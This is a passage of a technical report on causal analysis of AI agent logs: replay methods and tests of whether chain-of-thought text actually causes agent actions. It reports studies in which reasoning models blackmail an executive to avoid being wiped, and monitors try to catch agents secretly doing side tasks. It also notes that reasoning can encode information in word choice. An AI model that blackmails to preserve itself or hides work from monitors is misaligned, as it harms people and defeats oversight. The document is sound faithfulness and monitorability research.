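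Measuring an effect with fixed randomness requires exact agreement, which means an unchanged replay reproduces the reference bit for bit. Distributional agreement is enough for an effect with fresh randomness, so the restored and reference continuations only have to produce each outcome at nearly the same rate. For example, the refund agent's escalation rates in the two groups might have to be within 10 percentage points of each other. If it escalates about half the time, 200 continuations per group give the difference in rates a margin of error of about 10 points, so confirming agreement that close would take more than 200 per group.

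Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined earlier replay methods, including *DoVer*, *Who&When Pro* and Causal Agent Replay, and none of them reported such a certificate. Shah proposes reporting how often a replayed action matches the original, but gives no figure. Canale and Soulis's byte-for-byte check covers the recorded part of the run and does not test whether the model would continue as it did before. The check works partly because their simulated environment is deterministic.

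### Where replay is unavailable or misleading

Replaying a real payment would pay the customer again, and a sent email can't be taken back, so investigators use a simulation or a copy of the system with imitation tools. When the agent repeats a call, an imitation tool can return the recorded result. If the agent makes a new call after the change, the log has no result for it, and investigators have to simulate or guess the result.

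Exact replay may be impossible with a model on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed. They could compare four pairs of calls, and none reproduced the original text. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. The sample is small, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. Fresh-randomness effects can still be estimated with such a model if the company has not changed or withdrawn it and the replay can return any encrypted reasoning to the context.

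An edited history can also put the agent in a situation it would never meet. Suppose the refund agent has already paid £180 by mistake, and an investigator deletes the payment from the agent's context to see what it would have done without it. The shop's records still show the payment. If the agent checks them, it will find a refund that is missing from its context, and its reaction to that contradiction may have nothing to do with the original mistake. To measure the total effect of the payment, the investigator has to start the replay before the payment or change both the context and the records.

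Other people's messages create the same difficulty. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a chatbot's answers and then replays the user's recorded messages. This measures the effect of the answer with those messages held fixed, but the user wrote them in response to the original conversation. If the refund agent had asked for a photograph instead of an order number, a recorded reply of "it's 4471" would make no sense.

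Changed runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the wording of the pages reached in the two runs had a similarity of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring a total effect allows for this divergence, but measuring a direct effect requires the agent to repeat its original actions, some of which may not be available on the new page.

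### Deleting documents from a search agent

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay on a much larger scale, with a working retrieval system. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and answered each question with up to four Wikipedia searches. For each document the agent read, they went back to that point, deleted the document and re-ran the rest of the search. Doing this for a sample of 1,000 questions produced 23,322 observations.

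For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills to help with global warming. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage was not enough to answer the question by itself, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search, which found the party.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They also gave each document to a model on its own and measured whether it improved the answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. They found that 35.7% of the documents were useful to the agent by the deletion score but not to the standalone reader, and called these bridge documents.

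The 35.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because we would expect 35.6% if the two measures were independent. Only 3.3% of all documents helped the standalone reader, so nearly every document that mattered to the agent counts as a bridge.

It is also unclear how many of the individual effects are real. The median effect of a deletion was zero on all three measures, and the final answers were on average slightly better after a deletion than before it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used the same hardware, but they acknowledge that the model's outputs may still vary between runs. They report no placebo replays. Some deletions may have seemed harmful only because a small change to the context, or a rounding difference, sent the search in another direction.

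Separate evidence supports the proposed explanation of how bridge documents work. Names and topics that were more common in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. This comparison is observational, since nobody removed a name while leaving the rest of the document in place. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also did not intervene on the agent's reasoning, so their replays can show that a search depended on a passage, but not whether the agent's written thoughts about the passage influenced the next query.

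## Testing whether the chain of thought caused the action

Suppose the refund agent's log does include its chain of thought. Before escalating a £180 request, the model wrote, "This ticket is oddly worded, so I should escalate." That sentence could have caused the escalation, since it was in the context when the model chose the action. But the model might have escalated because of the ticket alone, whatever it had written first.

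A graph of this decision has three arrows:

- input → text (the ticket affects what the model writes)
- text → action (what the model writes affects what it does)
- input → action (the ticket affects the action without going through the text)

The ticket is a common cause of the text and the action, so the two could agree even if the text didn't cause the action. Researchers therefore intervene on different parts of the causal graph. They usually describe their results in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the action.

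| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The input | Whether the action changes and the text mentions the hint |
| Truncation or corruption | The text, with the input fixed | Whether the action changes |
| Edited intermediate | One entry in a form or checklist | Whether the action changes to the one the entry implies |
| Resampling | One sentence, replaced by another the model wrote | How often each action follows |
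| Mediation analysis | The input and the text, separately | How much of the input's effect passes through the text |

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. A researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keeps the cases where the model switches to B. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, the researcher counts it as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

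The test shows that the hint affected the answer, but it never changes the chain of thought independently of the input. It therefore measures whether the chain of thought reports a known cause, not whether it caused the answer. Even if the chain of thought omits the professor, the hint could still have affected the answer through it.

The score also depends on which classifier decides whether the text mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three automatic classifiers gave faithfulness rates spanning 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found that agreement between classifiers ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 depending on the type of hint, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of hint, a pipeline counted 883 texts as faithful that a Claude Sonnet judge counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice.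 Qwen 3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline and seventh under the judge.

Even a judge that usually agrees with people can be nearly useless here. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, report that their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. If all three figures come from the same sample, people found a mention in about 16% of the texts, so a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed with them about 84% of the time.

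### Truncating or corrupting the text

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then let the model finish. With the input unchanged, this directly tests whether the chain of thought affects the action. If the answer stays the same, the chain of thought seems not to have affected it.

An answer might also stay the same for other reasons. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it also remembers the fact. The deleted step might still have been enough by itself to produce the answer, which is the same problem that the but-for test has with backups.

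The result also depends on where the reasoning is cut. In half of the grid-world decisions in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the model's preferred action had stopped changing by 49% of the way through its reasoning. Deleting the second half of the reasoning would usually leave those actions unchanged, even if the first half had determined them.

Corrupting the reasoning text can also make it seem more influential than it is. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to intervene, truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the apparent effect came from the unusual format. Comparing the two versions showed that the content had a modest effect of its own. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a measure based on removing the text ranked two models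 in the wrong order, with a smaller effect for the more faithful one.

#### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the corruption test to an agent based on GPT-4o. Another model rewrote the agent's first reasoning step to contradict the original, and the agent then generated the remaining steps and the answer again. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the new answer was nearly the same as the old one despite a substantial change to the step. The violation density is the share of cases with a violation:

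violation density = violations / edited runs

The density of "up to 0.77" in the abstract is the overall figure for 30 runs (23 of 30), not a maximum. By subject, the rates were 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These rates can't all come from the same 30 runs, because 96% requires at least 23 runs and 92% at least 12, which already makes 35. The paper mentions 500 queries elsewhere, so the subject rates may come from a larger sample.

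In one run, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave its usual answer, with a similarity of 0.97 to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was a "narrative veneer". But the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. If that correction led to the right answer, the text did affect the action, yet the test still recorded a violation. The result shows that the first step had little total effect on the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about the whole chain of thought. The low violation rate in mathematics fits this reading, since a model can't correct a calculation from memory as easily as a well-known fact.

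#### Results that point in opposite directions

In another experiment, the grid-world researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, and the reasoning influenced the action more than the prompt did. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the unusual format explains little of the effect.

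*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers added a wrong conclusion to the end of a model's reasoning and measured which of seven actions the model then favoured. It followed the planted conclusion in 10.3% of cases when it answered with a single token and in 50.0% when it answered in JSON. In the other cases, it worked out its own action again. The text was the same in both conditions, so an estimate of its influence can depend heavily on the answer format.

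*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of navigation models, found that replacing the reasoning changed where the model decided to go. To test whether the model was merely copying words such as "turn right", the researchers kept the description of the scene and reversed only the direction. The decisions still changed, but the reversed words were the ones the model might have been copying, so the control doesn't rule out copying.

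### When the output is a movement

Driving models make it possible to compare what a model writes with a physical action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then produce a path for the car. They edited the reason, kept the camera images fixed and measured how far the path moved on average. To exclude the effect of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase:

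effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

The table shows results for three of the models on the same real driving scenes. The last column gives how often the unedited path went to the side the model had stated, counting only scenes where it stated left or right.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Went the stated way |
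|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasons match its paths in 89% of these scenes, and in 187 of 202 scenes on another benchmark. But replacing its decision with one from a different scene barely changes the path, though deleting the text has a much larger effect. Most of the agreement between reason and path therefore seems to come from the camera images, which affect both. Someone who read only the logs would probably rate AutoVLA's reasoning as the most faithful of the three.

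Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. The content of its text affects its path more than in the other models, but whether it writes "left" or "right" barely predicts which way it then goes.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because changing what the text said had at most 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding standard, because blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the road. It may also be appropriate for a false sentence to have little effect when the camera images contradict it. If the text says "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, a driver would want the text to have no effect, but the test would count that as weak coupling.

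In a separate test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object that the model had cited as its reason, then let it write a new reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the model's path did not always follow them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated decision from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but drove almost the same path.

### Editing a structured intermediate

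It is often unclear how an edit to free-text reasoning should change the action. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. For example, the refund agent might fill in a checklist with "amount above £100: yes" and "fraud score above 0.7: yes", and escalate only if both are "yes". If a researcher changes the second entry to "no", the only correct action is to pay.

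Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on four benchmarks. They first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own intermediate structure. They then edited the structure and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited version. These are the averages across the 12 models:

| Task | Intermediate structure | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
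|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marking checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements about tables | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 23% |

Some of the drop between the two columns would occur even if the models relied entirely on the structure. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would be consistent before the edit in 80% of cases and both before and after it in 64%, a gap of 16 points caused only by the difficulty of the rule.

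To separate difficulty from unfaithfulness, the researchers had the model pass its checklist, query or trace to a tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. But the tool's output also became the final decision, so the model could no longer answer directly from the input. The smaller gap could be due to removing either the difficult calculation or this input → action arrow.

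The effect of model size is a better indication of whether difficulty caused the gaps. On the chemistry task, larger models generally had smaller gaps, as expected if difficulty was the cause. On the programming task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but with both its own trace and the altered one only 16% of the time. A model that can work out the output directly from the program doesn't need the trace, and may not follow one that has been altered to be wrong.

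The original prompt did not say that anyone might edit the structure, so a contradiction could have looked like a mistake. Telling the models to trust the structure over everything else had mixed results. For Qwen-3 8B, consistency before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but fell from 31% to 21% on the claims task. Training it to follow edits raised consistency on the chemistry task to 73%, but left consistency on the claims task at 29%, even though the model's accuracy on claims rose from 63% to 92%.

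Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The models may treat the two kinds of edit differently, or the difference may come from problem difficulty, because the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder problems.

### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that handwritten edits to the chain of thought give misleading results because the model would not have written them at that point. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. To get an on-policy edit, they resample the next sentence many times, keep one with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan, and let the model continue from there.

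The researchers tested this in a fictional scenario designed to provoke blackmail. An AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence.

Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed the rate of blackmail very little when they were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some prevented blackmail completely. In the text that immediately followed, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the chain of thought doesn't matter.

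The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a sentence the model wrote itself may express doubt and also mention a specific problem with the plan. The larger effect comes from the whole sentence, and it isn't clear how much of it is due to the doubt.

#### Resilience and effect

Removing a sentence is harder than adding one, because the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience:

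1. Resample the text from the target sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, resample again from that sentence and add one to the count.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears. The count is the sentence's resilience.

They then measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never returns:

effect = divergence between (outcomes with the content absent) and (outcomes with the sentence present)

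The divergence is 0 if the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution. A simpler version, which doesn't require the content to stay absent, gave similar scores to every type of sentence, but the stricter version distinguished between them.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was also very small, about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points when two outcomes are about equally likely. Adding self-preservation sentences had almost no effect either. Sentences that planned an action, such as sending the executive a threatening email, had larger effects.

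Part of the score for plans comes from the method itself. A continuation that never contains anything like a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such continuations almost guarantees a difference. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements too, so their low score is more convincing.

The result shows that the stated wish to survive did little to cause the blackmail. It doesn't show that the threat of being wiped had no influence, because the emails describing the threat stayed in the context throughout. The threat could have affected the action directly, or through sentences about plans and leverage. Testing this would require changing the emails. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and warn that they did not measure what happens inside the model.

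### Measuring how much passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava use mediation analysis to question the hint test. They run the model on a question with and without a hint, and save both chains of thought. They then combine each version of the question with each version of the text. Suppose a colleague adds "I think this is fraud" to the refund agent's ticket, and the agent's chain of thought never mentions the remark. The chance of escalation in the four combinations might be:

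| | Text written without the remark | Text written with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket without the remark | 20% | 50% |
| Ticket with the remark | 35% | 70% |

The direct effect changes only the ticket:

direct effect = 35% − 20% = 15 points

The indirect effect changes only the text:

indirect effect = 50% − 20% = 30 points

The hint test would count this text as unfaithful, although the larger part of the remark's effect passes through it. The two effects don't add up to the total of 50 points because the remark has a larger effect when the matching text is present. Mahale's definition, which subtracts the direct effect from the total, would give a mediated effect of 35 points.

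On three small models, Zaman and Srivastava's version of the hint test labeled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. But with the professor hint, the indirect effect, meaning the part that passes through the text, was distinguishable from zero for every model and dataset, even though the texts did not mention the hint. Most of the effect was direct when hidden metadata gave away the answer, while more of it passed through the text when black squares marked the suggested option. For one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so its chain of thought partly counteracted the hint.

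Macar and colleagues found similar results by transferring a chain of thought one sentence at a time. They took 40 questions for which a professor's hint made a wrong answer more likely, and for each one chose a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the opening sentences of that chain of thought. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. They describe the hint as nudging many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

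However, the experiment used only texts that had ended in the hinted answer. Such a text would tend to lead the model to that answer even if the hint had not affected what was written. The experiment shows that the text leads the model to the answer, but by itself it doesn't show how much the hint influenced the text.

#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a cause may be incomplete without being unfaithful. As evidence, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16.

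This measure can't fall as k increases, so the rise is not surprising. If every text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. An investigator normally has only the text from the run that failed, and 15 more samples can't show what that text left out. The results for the metadata and black-square hints are more informative, because the small models almost never mentioned these hints and extra samples hardly helped.

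Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Their definition of a faithful text has four requirements: its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the text includes every important cause, and the reasoning follows sound rules. Mediation analysis can support the first two, while the hint test checks the third for a single cause. Much of the disagreement is about whether a text that fails the third requirement should be called faithful. For a causal graph, whether the text affected the action and whether it includes every important cause are separate questions. The escalation can depend on the agent's text, which justifies an arrow from the text to the escalation, while the colleague's remark remains a cause that the text does not mention.

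### Scoring only the correct answers

The choice of cases can change a faithfulness score even if the test is sound. Some researchers score only problems that the model answered correctly, since it is hard to say what a wrong answer should change to. Pan and Pan (2026) measured the effect of this choice on arithmetic problems in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They changed one intermediate value in each problem, used a program to calculate the new correct answer, and counted a model as complying if it gave that answer.

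GLM-5.3 complied on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. The published rates imply these counts:

| Original answer | Problems | Complied after the edit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

If A is 1 when the model complies and C is 1 when its original answer is correct, the gap between the two scores is:

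gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when A and C tend to occur together. For GLM-5.3 it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the association.

One possible reason is that an easy problem makes both a correct original answer and a correct response to the edit more likely. Another is that some runs take a shortcut. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 follow the text and all reach the correct answer, while the other 50 ignore it, guess from a cue, and are correct only 10 times. Runs that follow the text make up 50% of all runs but 83% of the correct ones (50 of 60), so scoring only correct answers would make the model look much more faithful than it is.

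Pan and Pan's data give some support to difficulty as an explanation for the gap. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, though this doesn't prove that they cause it. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in the main runs, and their shortcut model predicted gaps 6 to 12 times larger than those observed. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 points across the four models that made mistakes, but the 95% interval included zero for two of them.

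The edited problems were separate tasks, and the model never had to continue from an altered version of its own reasoning. Compliance here means solving the changed problem, so it is a weak test of whether the original text caused the original answer. The formula still applies because it works for any yes-or-no score.

Other tests select their cases too. The hint test keeps only answers that changed to the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava also use a test in which researchers train the model to forget one reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. They can apply this test only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. An investigator would make the equivalent mistake with an agent by testing the reasoning only in successful runs and then applying the score to a failure. If the refund agent's text affected its actions more often on easy tickets,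 that score would be too high for the unusual ticket under investigation.

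## When a chain of thought may be a node in the graph

A chain of thought can drive an action, accompany it or misdescribe it, so a node labeled "chain of thought" needs a stated meaning. Take the refund agent's sentence, "This ticket is oddly worded, so I should escalate." An investigator could put it in the graph for three purposes:

- as an event, because the model wrote those words and had them in its context when it produced a later output
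- as a cause, because the meaning of the sentence led the model to escalate
- as a report, because the sentence is evidence of a suspicion that the log doesn't otherwise record

An event needs only a good log. A cause needs experiments, and a report needs a known error rate.

### The text as an event

Any text that was in the context of a later output can be an event in the graph. Wang and colleagues count reasoning steps, along with tool calls, among the execution units of their provenance graph. An arrow from a sentence of reasoning to an escalation means only that the model had the sentence in its context when it escalated. The sentence doesn't have to be true or even readable, so an encrypted block of reasoning can also be an event.

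It can be harder to establish which later contexts contained the text. Suppose the refund agent finishes its reply and the customer writes again the next day. OpenAI's documentation describes a setting that controls whether the model then sees the previous day's reasoning. By default, GPT-5.6 models include it and earlier models leave it out. Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn, but many of its older ones keep only the current turn's. Two developers could therefore have identical logs but need different graphs. Each OpenAI response includes the setting that was used, so a developer can log it.

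If the software removed the chain of thought, the graph should have no direct arrow from it to the next day's actions. The chain of thought could still affect those actions through something it led the agent to write, such as a message asking for a receipt.

### The content as a cause

It is a much stronger claim that the content of the text caused the action. The claim is defensible if all of these conditions hold:

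1. The log contains the raw text, not a summary.
2. The text was in the context before the model wrote the action.
3. Changing the content changes the action more than resampling text with the same content does.
4. The action changes in the way the new content implies.
5. Someone has measured how much the input affects the action when the text stays the same.
6. The tests used the same model and the same kind of task.

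A summary can't be the cause, because the thinking model never receives it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The summary and the action are both effects of the hidden text:

summary ← hidden reasoning → action

The two may agree closely, but drawing an arrow between them would repeat the mistake of drawing one from the fraud check to the escalation.

Summaries may also lose information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether a monitoring model could catch agents secretly doing a side task (*Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026). When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor read its reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summarised reasoning. However, monitors caught Sonnet very often even without its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement.

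The second condition excludes explanations that a model writes after acting. Such a note can affect later actions, but not the one it explains.

To see why the next three conditions matter, suppose an investigator can edit the refund agent's reasoning and runs 200 continuations of each version:

| Ticket | Text in the context | Escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | Original | 160 (80%) |
| Odd wording | Resampled, same meaning | 150 (75%) |
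| Odd wording | Resampled, concludes that the claim is consistent and the agent should pay | 60 (30%) |
| Ordinary wording | Original | 110 (55%) |

The effect of the content is 45 percentage points (75% − 30%), with a margin of error of about 9 points. Comparing the third row with the first would give 50 points, but five of those could come from rewording or chance.

The action also has to change in the right way. If a text recommending payment made the agent ask for a photograph, the text would have had an effect, but the model would not have been following its meaning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can fail to reflect the model's computation, and each would give a different pattern here:

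- The model justifies an answer it has already settled on. Changing the content would make no difference.
- The model needs the extra tokens to compute with, but their meaning is irrelevant. Deleting the text would change the action, while rewriting it would not change the action in the way the new meaning implies.
- The model encodes information in its exact choice of words. Even a paraphrase would change the action.

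Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because no single one detects all three.

Readers also have to be able to understand the text. Davies and Bearman mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents included "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning, presumably because readers would not have understood it. They suggest that developers publish a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

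The investigator must also measure how much of the ticket's influence bypasses the text. In the last row of the table, replacing the ticket with an ordinary one while keeping the original text lowers the escalation rate from 80% to 55%, so at least some of the influence does. The graph therefore also needs an arrow directly from the ticket to the escalation. Without it, a developer might expect that preventing the suspicious sentence would remove the ticket's influence. The 25-point estimate is rough because the text now describes odd wording that the ticket doesn't have, and the model may react to the contradiction.

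The final condition is probably the easiest to neglect. Researchers can edit the reasoning of open-weight models, but the agent under investigation often runs on a different model that is hosted. In earlier experiments, the influence of the reasoning text varied so much between models, tasks and answer formats that we can't assume a result from one holds for another.

A text that fails these tests may still have contributed to the action, because the ticket could have led to the same action without it. The analyst can keep the text in the graph as an event and mark its causal arrow to the action as unsupported, which does not mean the text was shown to have no influence.

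### The text as a report of something unrecorded

A chain of thought with no influence of its own could still reveal a hidden common cause. In the refund logs, suspicion creates a false effect of 0.48 for the fraud check. This false effect would disappear if the chain of thought recorded the suspicion perfectly and an investigator adjusted for it.

Suppose instead that the text is correct in 80% of runs, whether or not the model is suspicious, and that its errors are unrelated to the check and the escalation. In 1,000 runs, 500 have a text that expresses suspicion. The model was actually suspicious in 400 of these and not in the other 100. We would expect:

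| Text expresses suspicion? | Fraud check? | Runs | Escalations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 370 | 290 | 78.4% |
| Yes | No | 130 | 50 | 38.5% |
| No | Yes | 130 | 80 | 61.5% |
| No | No | 370 | 80 | 21.6% |

The first row combines 360 suspicious runs, 288 of which end in escalation, with 10 other runs, 2 of which do. The gap between runs with and without a check is 39.9 points for both kinds of text, so adjusting for the text reduces the false effect only from 0.48 to 0.40.

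If the text is correct with probability q, the remaining false effect is:

0.6 × [0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) − 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q))]

The 0.6 is the escalation rate of suspicious runs (80%) minus that of other runs (20%). Among runs whose text expresses suspicion, the first fraction is the share that were really suspicious when there was a check, and the second is the share when there was none. Runs whose text expresses no suspicion give the same result by symmetry.

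| Text is correct | Remaining false effect |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

The adjustment works badly at 80% because the fraud check, which matches the suspicion in 90% of runs, is a better sign of suspicion than the text. The check therefore still carries a lot of information about the suspicion after the investigator adjusts for the text.

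An investigator who knows how accurate the text is can do better. Of the 500 runs with a check, 370 have a text that expresses suspicion. If x of the 500 were really suspicious, then:

0.8x + 0.2(500 − x) = 370

This gives x = 450, which is correct. The same calculation for the 370 of these runs that ended in escalation gives 360 suspicious ones, so the escalation rate for suspicious runs with a check is 360/450 = 80%. The rate without a check is also 80%, so the false effect disappears. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. An investigator who assumed the text was correct 85% of the time would still find an effect of 24 percentage points.

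The text's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe the suspicion directly, but hint tests suggest that omissions are common. Suppose the text mentions suspicion in 25% of suspicious runs and never in the others. Adjusting for mentions would still leave a false effect of 0.42, because the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that a run was not suspicious. However, the 125 runs with a mention would all be suspicious, so an investigator who looked only at those runs would correctly find that the check has no effect.

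Another model often decides what a chain of thought expresses, and *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, a LessWrong post, warns that such automated readers can be a substantial source of error. If the agent's text is correct 90% of the time and the reader classifies it correctly 90% of the time, the label is correct in only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs.

All these figures assume that neither the check nor the escalation affects the text. A model that writes its text after running a check might justify the check with a suspicion it never had, and the text's errors would then depend on the actions. The figures also assume that the text doesn't influence either action. If it affects both, it is another common cause, and a yes-or-no label for suspicion may not capture everything in the text that affects them.

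### What providers expose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw chain of thought of their hosted models from ordinary developers. OpenAI's models can return a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each reasoning step always has an encrypted signature, but its summary may be empty. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can run, do return the raw text for purposes such as safety research, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025).

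| What the developer gets | As an event | As a cause | As a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Yes | Yes, if it meets the conditions | Yes, with a known error rate |
| Summary | Only as a sign of the hidden text | No | Yes, but the summariser adds errors |
| Encrypted block | Yes, unread | Only its presence, not its content | No |
| Nothing | No | No | No |

A model may have written reasoning even if the summary is empty. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant reproduced a fault that returned empty summaries on GPT-5.2 and two versions of GPT-5.4. The reasoning token count OpenAI reports with each response is a better indication of whether the model reasoned.

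Text that looks like reasoning in a log may be something else. Some Claude models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a developer turns on summaries, these updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so an investigator could mistake an update for the agent's reason for acting.

#### Limits on experiments

Providers also restrict what an investigator can change. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let it continue without the reasoning. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, for several other models, to accounts created since 31 August 2026. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning if a developer edits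 or inserts something before it. Both companies do this to stop others from extracting the reasoning and training models on it.

With these models, an investigator can't replace the refund agent's ticket while keeping the reasoning that followed it, and so can't measure how much of the ticket's effect bypasses the written reasoning. The investigator can still change a fraud score that arrived after the reasoning, because the restriction applies only to what came before the reasoning.

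The investigator can't rewrite the reasoning either. If a developer types new text into an empty reasoning field and sends it back, Anthropic's server ignores the text and restores the original from the encrypted copy. Someone who didn't know this could edit the field, see no change in the agent's action and conclude that the reasoning had no influence, even though the model received the same reasoning both times.

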